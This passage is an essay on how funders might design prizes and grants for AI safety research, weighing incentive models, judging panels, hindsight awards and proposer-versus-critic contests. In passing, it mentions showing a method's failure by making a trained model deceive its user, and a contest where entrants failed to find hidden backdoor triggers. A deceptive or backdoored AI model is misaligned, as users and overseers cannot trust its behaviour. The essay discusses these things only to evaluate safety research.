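Verifying a very low failure rate takes fewer trials if safeguards are combined and each is tested separately. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and an identity check wrongly admits one malicious user in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur together only once in a million attempts. Ruling out higher rates would take about 3,000 trials for each safeguard, or 6,000 in total, compared with three million to test the one-in-a-million rate directly. But an attacker skilled enough to fool the identity check may also be good at tricking the model, so the funder would have to pay someone to test the combination as well.

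### The work that nobody measures

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employer who can measure only some of an employee's work. In an example from AI safety, a research team divides its time between *m* months improving a safety method's test score and *u* months investigating whether the method would work outside the test. The funder can see the score but can't judge the investigation.

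The team enjoys its work and would do 10 months of it for a fixed salary. Any more becomes a burden, which depends only on the total time. With a fixed salary, the team loses nothing by spending five months on the investigation and five on improving the score, as the funder asks. If the funder adds $20,000 for each month's worth of improvement in the score, moving a month from the investigation to the score earns the team $20,000 without adding to the burden, so it moves all five. It also works longer, until the extra pay no longer makes up for the burden of another month, which we assume happens at 12 months.

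Whether the funder gains depends on how the two kinds of work fit together:

| Value of the work to the funder | Fixed salary (m = 5, u = 5) | Payment for the score (m = 12, u = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Each month is worth $200,000 on its own | $2 million | $2.4 million |
| The score is worthless without the investigation ($80,000 × m × u) | $2 million | Nothing |

In the first row, a higher score is useful by itself. Paying for it raises the value of the work by $400,000 and costs $240,000 in bonuses, so the funder gains. In the second row, the funder gets more work but no benefit from it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when an employer can measure part of the work perfectly.

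Real researchers would not drop the investigation entirely, because many care whether their methods work. But entrants in the food contest that XPRIZE ran from 2020 to 2024, who had to make substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet, faced the same pressure. One told AgFunderNews, in *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists*, that many teams had diverted resources to a product for the competition instead of one ready for the market. Matching the protein content of meat, for example, could spoil the taste or texture.

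A prize for results also doesn't reward sharing knowledge. OscarD points out that competitors have a reason to hide early results, useful tools and failed attempts, so rival teams may repeat each other's work. Smaller prizes for partial results would reduce the problem if winners had to publish those results.

The model is a weaker objection when a prize attracts people who would otherwise do no safety research, since they have no unmeasured safety work to abandon. A funder can also divide the tasks, as Holmström and Milgrom suggest for employers. It could pay one team for its score and give another a fixed grant to investigate whether the score measures what it is meant to. The fixed grant protects the investigation if the second team can get access to the methods and good researchers don't all leave for the prize.

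### Expert panels

Instead of writing a detailed specification, a funder can ask experts to recognise good work, as in the grand prize that OscarD describes. The odds of a correct decision depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each of nine judges has a 90% chance of recognising a real solution. A real solution then has only a 39% chance of winning if all nine must agree, but a 95% chance if seven votes are enough. If the judges made their mistakes independently, a false solution that each had a 10% chance of accepting would get seven votes only about three times in a million. But alignment researchers read the same papers and share many assumptions, so if one of them wrongly accepts an argument, most of them may well do the same.

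Entrants also need to know what will persuade the judges. Rethink Priorities warns against a standard that amounts to five alignment researchers thinking a proposal will work, because outsiders may not spend months on a problem under it. OscarD adds that entrants who can guess the judges' tastes may try to look good instead of doing good work.

XPRIZE's food contest shows how unclear judging can harm a prize. XPRIZE offered $15 million, including $7 million, $2 million and $1 million for the best three products. In early 2023, midway through the contest, it gave the main sponsor a 90-day right of first refusal over entrants' future investment and licensing deals. Several companies withdrew, because a firm that needs to raise money can't easily make investors wait three months for a rival's decision. Six teams reached the final in July 2024, and in September XPRIZE told them nobody had won.

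Four finalists said in a joint statement that they had met all the pass/fail criteria and that, under the rules, the three highest scorers should then win. Kantha Shelke, a food scientist and one of the judges, said that no team had reached the minimum score, which covered factors including nutrition, taste, cost and environmental impact. A contestant replied that the public guidelines contained no minimum score. XPRIZE answered that its documents did not guarantee an award and left the decision to the judges. XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* praised the teams' progress and noted that they had received $3 million at the semi-final stage.

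XPRIZE may well have been within its rights, since courts usually uphold judges who stay within the powers the rules give them. The judges may also have been right about the products. A minimum score is sensible, but it can't guide entrants' work if they don't know about it. Some finalists said they had spent far more than XPRIZE gave them and would not have entered if they had known how it would end. The next funder who offers a prize at the judges' discretion may have to offer more money to attract the same teams.

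Clear rules don't help if the judges have no time to read the entries. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, describes how AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the field. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. It now lists 1,665. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. Members can get help from outside reviewers, but those reviewers are also in demand elsewhere. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have tripled in a year to 60,000.

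STOC responded by limiting each person to five papers and requiring named human authors and a 20-to-30-minute video in which one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. That rule suits a conference, where people come to learn from the speakers, but a funder who wanted a working safety method would be foolish to refuse one because its inventor explained it badly. ICLR limits authors to 20 papers each, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. A similar rule for a prize would restrict the unknown entrants that prizes are supposed to attract.

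Judging at this scale is also expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million in money and resources to support mathematicians who assess AI-produced research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). OpenAI's collection held 719 mathematics papers by then. If the whole sum went to reviewing them, it would come to about $21,000 per paper.

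DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that the flood of results will overwhelm human judges, because people have limited attention and a result becomes part of mathematics only after others have read, criticised and absorbed it. This is a good argument about understanding, but it is less convincing about finding errors, where AI can share the work. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger says many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. A chart in the article shows the results of searches for counterexamples to papers' claims. The share of papers with a major error fell from 5.95% of 656 papers before August 2026 to 1.46% of 137 in August and September. The later figure represents only two papers, but the share with no counterexample at all also rose, from 36% to 61%. Wider use of AI checks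 is a plausible reason, although the two groups of papers may differ in other ways.

Alignment proposals would be harder to check than mathematics. An AI reviewer can find a faulty step in a proof, but it can't test a claim about a system that nobody has built yet. A funder would also need a reason to trust the AI reviewer's judgment of whether AI systems are trustworthy. The best use of AI is probably to reject entries with clear errors, so that human judges have time to discuss the few that remain.

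### Payment in hindsight

A funder can avoid having to predict results by paying for work after it has proved useful. For example, a jury could easily have recognised PageRank's value ten years after it was invented, even though nobody could have specified it in advance.

Max Harms has begun to do this for corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, shared among about two dozen researchers. Rubi Hudson received a $14,000 award for a method of constructing goals that accept updates. Harms plans to award more than $60,000 in December.

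The prizes can't have caused the work they reward, because the researchers had already done it. They can encourage future work only if people expect more prizes to follow. So far the prizes have averaged about $3,000 a person, too little to persuade anyone to spend a year on a problem. Harms hopes that they will become regular, predictable and large, and admits that the current choices are ad hoc and reflect one person's judgement. Harms also deliberately chose less established people over several of the field's most important thinkers. This is reasonable for a small budget, but a large fund with the same policy would weaken its own incentive, because researchers would expect to lose their chance of a prize if they became too successful.

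A reader of OscarD's essay proposed a much larger scheme, the Rolling Hindsight Prize. It would reward whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years, starting in 2027. Ten successive juries would judge each year's contributions, the first after one year and the last after ten. Each jury would award $10 million, so the 100 awards would cost $1 billion. Spending would peak in 2037, when ten juries would each judge a different year.

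Repeated judging limits how much money goes to a fashionable mistake. A method that looked impressive in 2028 but failed in 2031 would win early awards and no later ones. But the later juries, which are the best informed, provide the weakest incentive because researchers wait longest for their awards. To a researcher who values money 10% less for each year of delay, $10 million in ten years is worth about $3.5 million today. Few academics could support themselves on the chance of a later award, so they would need a salary or an investor willing to buy a share of any future award.

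Delaying payment lets the donor invest the money in the meantime. OscarD suggests that high returns could easily more than double the value of a prize fund. Another reader objected that this helps only if the donor expects better returns than the researcher does. If both expect their money to double in a year, the researcher will value $1 million now as much as $2 million next year, and the donor gains nothing by waiting. Donors with early access to shares in AI companies might well earn more than a typical researcher, so they could still benefit from waiting.

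### Contests between proposers and critics

Judges find it easier to assess a specific objection than to search for every flaw themselves. One proposed tournament would therefore pair a "builder", who suggests how to make a safe AI system, with a "breaker", who tries to show that it would fail, while a judge moderates the discussion. Each judge would see several pairs and rank the builders and breakers separately. Discussions could be written and anonymous so that judges would not favour famous names. The Alignment Research Center already used counterexamples to judge its 2022 contest, but its own staff looked for them, whereas the tournament would pay outsiders to do so.

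For a large reward, the search for flaws would need to continue after the contest. A funder might pay $300,000 when the judges accept a method and another $700,000 after two years if nobody has shown that it fails. Anyone who showed that the method fails could receive $200,000. The proposer would have a strong reason to look for flaws before submitting, because a failure could forfeit the second payment.

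But critics would tend to ignore the methods that look most promising, which most need checking because developers are most likely to adopt them. Suppose examining a method properly costs $30,000. If a critic sees a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, the expected reward is $40,000 and the search is worthwhile. If the method looks good and the chance is only 10%, the expected reward is $20,000, so nobody looks. The funder could solve this by paying some critics a fixed fee, whatever they found.

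The contest works well when a critic can demonstrate the failure, for example by making a model trained with the method deceive its user. When the dispute is about a system that doesn't exist yet, neither side can demonstrate much, and the judge may choose the better debater. A method may also survive because its critics were weak. In Jane Street's contest, no entrant identified the hardest triggers, even though every entrant knew they were there.

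### Payment for parts, and the case for grants

OscarD thinks the best candidates for prizes are tools for checking how people use powerful computers. One is a device that would let an existing data centre run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype or commit to buying a set number of devices. The specification might require the device to slow ordinary use by no more than 5% and to make training at least 100 times slower, even after a team of engineers had spent six months trying to get round it. Those figures are invented, but a laboratory could measure all of them.

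A commitment to buy and install the devices has a smaller proxy gap than payment for a prototype, because an unused prototype would not stop anyone from training a model. A developer could still train models in a data centre without the devices. They would be worth paying for if governments had agreed to limit training and needed a way to check compliance, but they would not make any model better aligned.

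Rethink Priorities also leans towards several smaller problems instead of one large one, and towards engineering tasks with a clear result. Different contests could attract mathematicians, programmers and philosophers. The example of the research team suggests that each part should also be valuable on its own. A device that protects a model's weights from thieves is useful even if nobody solves alignment, but a high score on an honesty test may be worth very little until someone shows that it predicts honest behaviour in use.

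That leaves much important work without a specification, including the research that would make better specifications possible. Grants are the obvious way to pay for it. A researcher on a fixed salary has no financial reason to prefer the measurable part of a problem, can publish a failed attempt without losing a prize, and doesn't need savings or investors to fund the work. Rethink Priorities suggests that very large salaries for alignment researchers might be better than a huge prize, because they pay for full-time work and don't require the funder to run a contest.

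Its cost estimates seem to support this, but comparing them with a salary overstates the prize's cost, because the funder pays only if someone wins. Rethink Priorities guessed that a reasonably successful prize might attract 175,000 hours of research, which comes to about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher who earns $300,000 for 2,000 hours a year. If there were a 5% chance of a winner, the expected cost would be about $290 an hour, and the funder would have a solution whenever it had to pay. The estimate of hours is also very rough, since it comes from a 16-hour investigation and a comparison with famous mathematics prizes.

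Grant committees, like prize juries, have limited time and can fall for flattery. They can also misjudge people they don't know. But a bad grant usually wastes only the money granted, while a prize for a badly specified version of alignment could lead dozens of teams to work on the wrong problem for years. The winner's method would also carry the endorsement of the largest award in the field.
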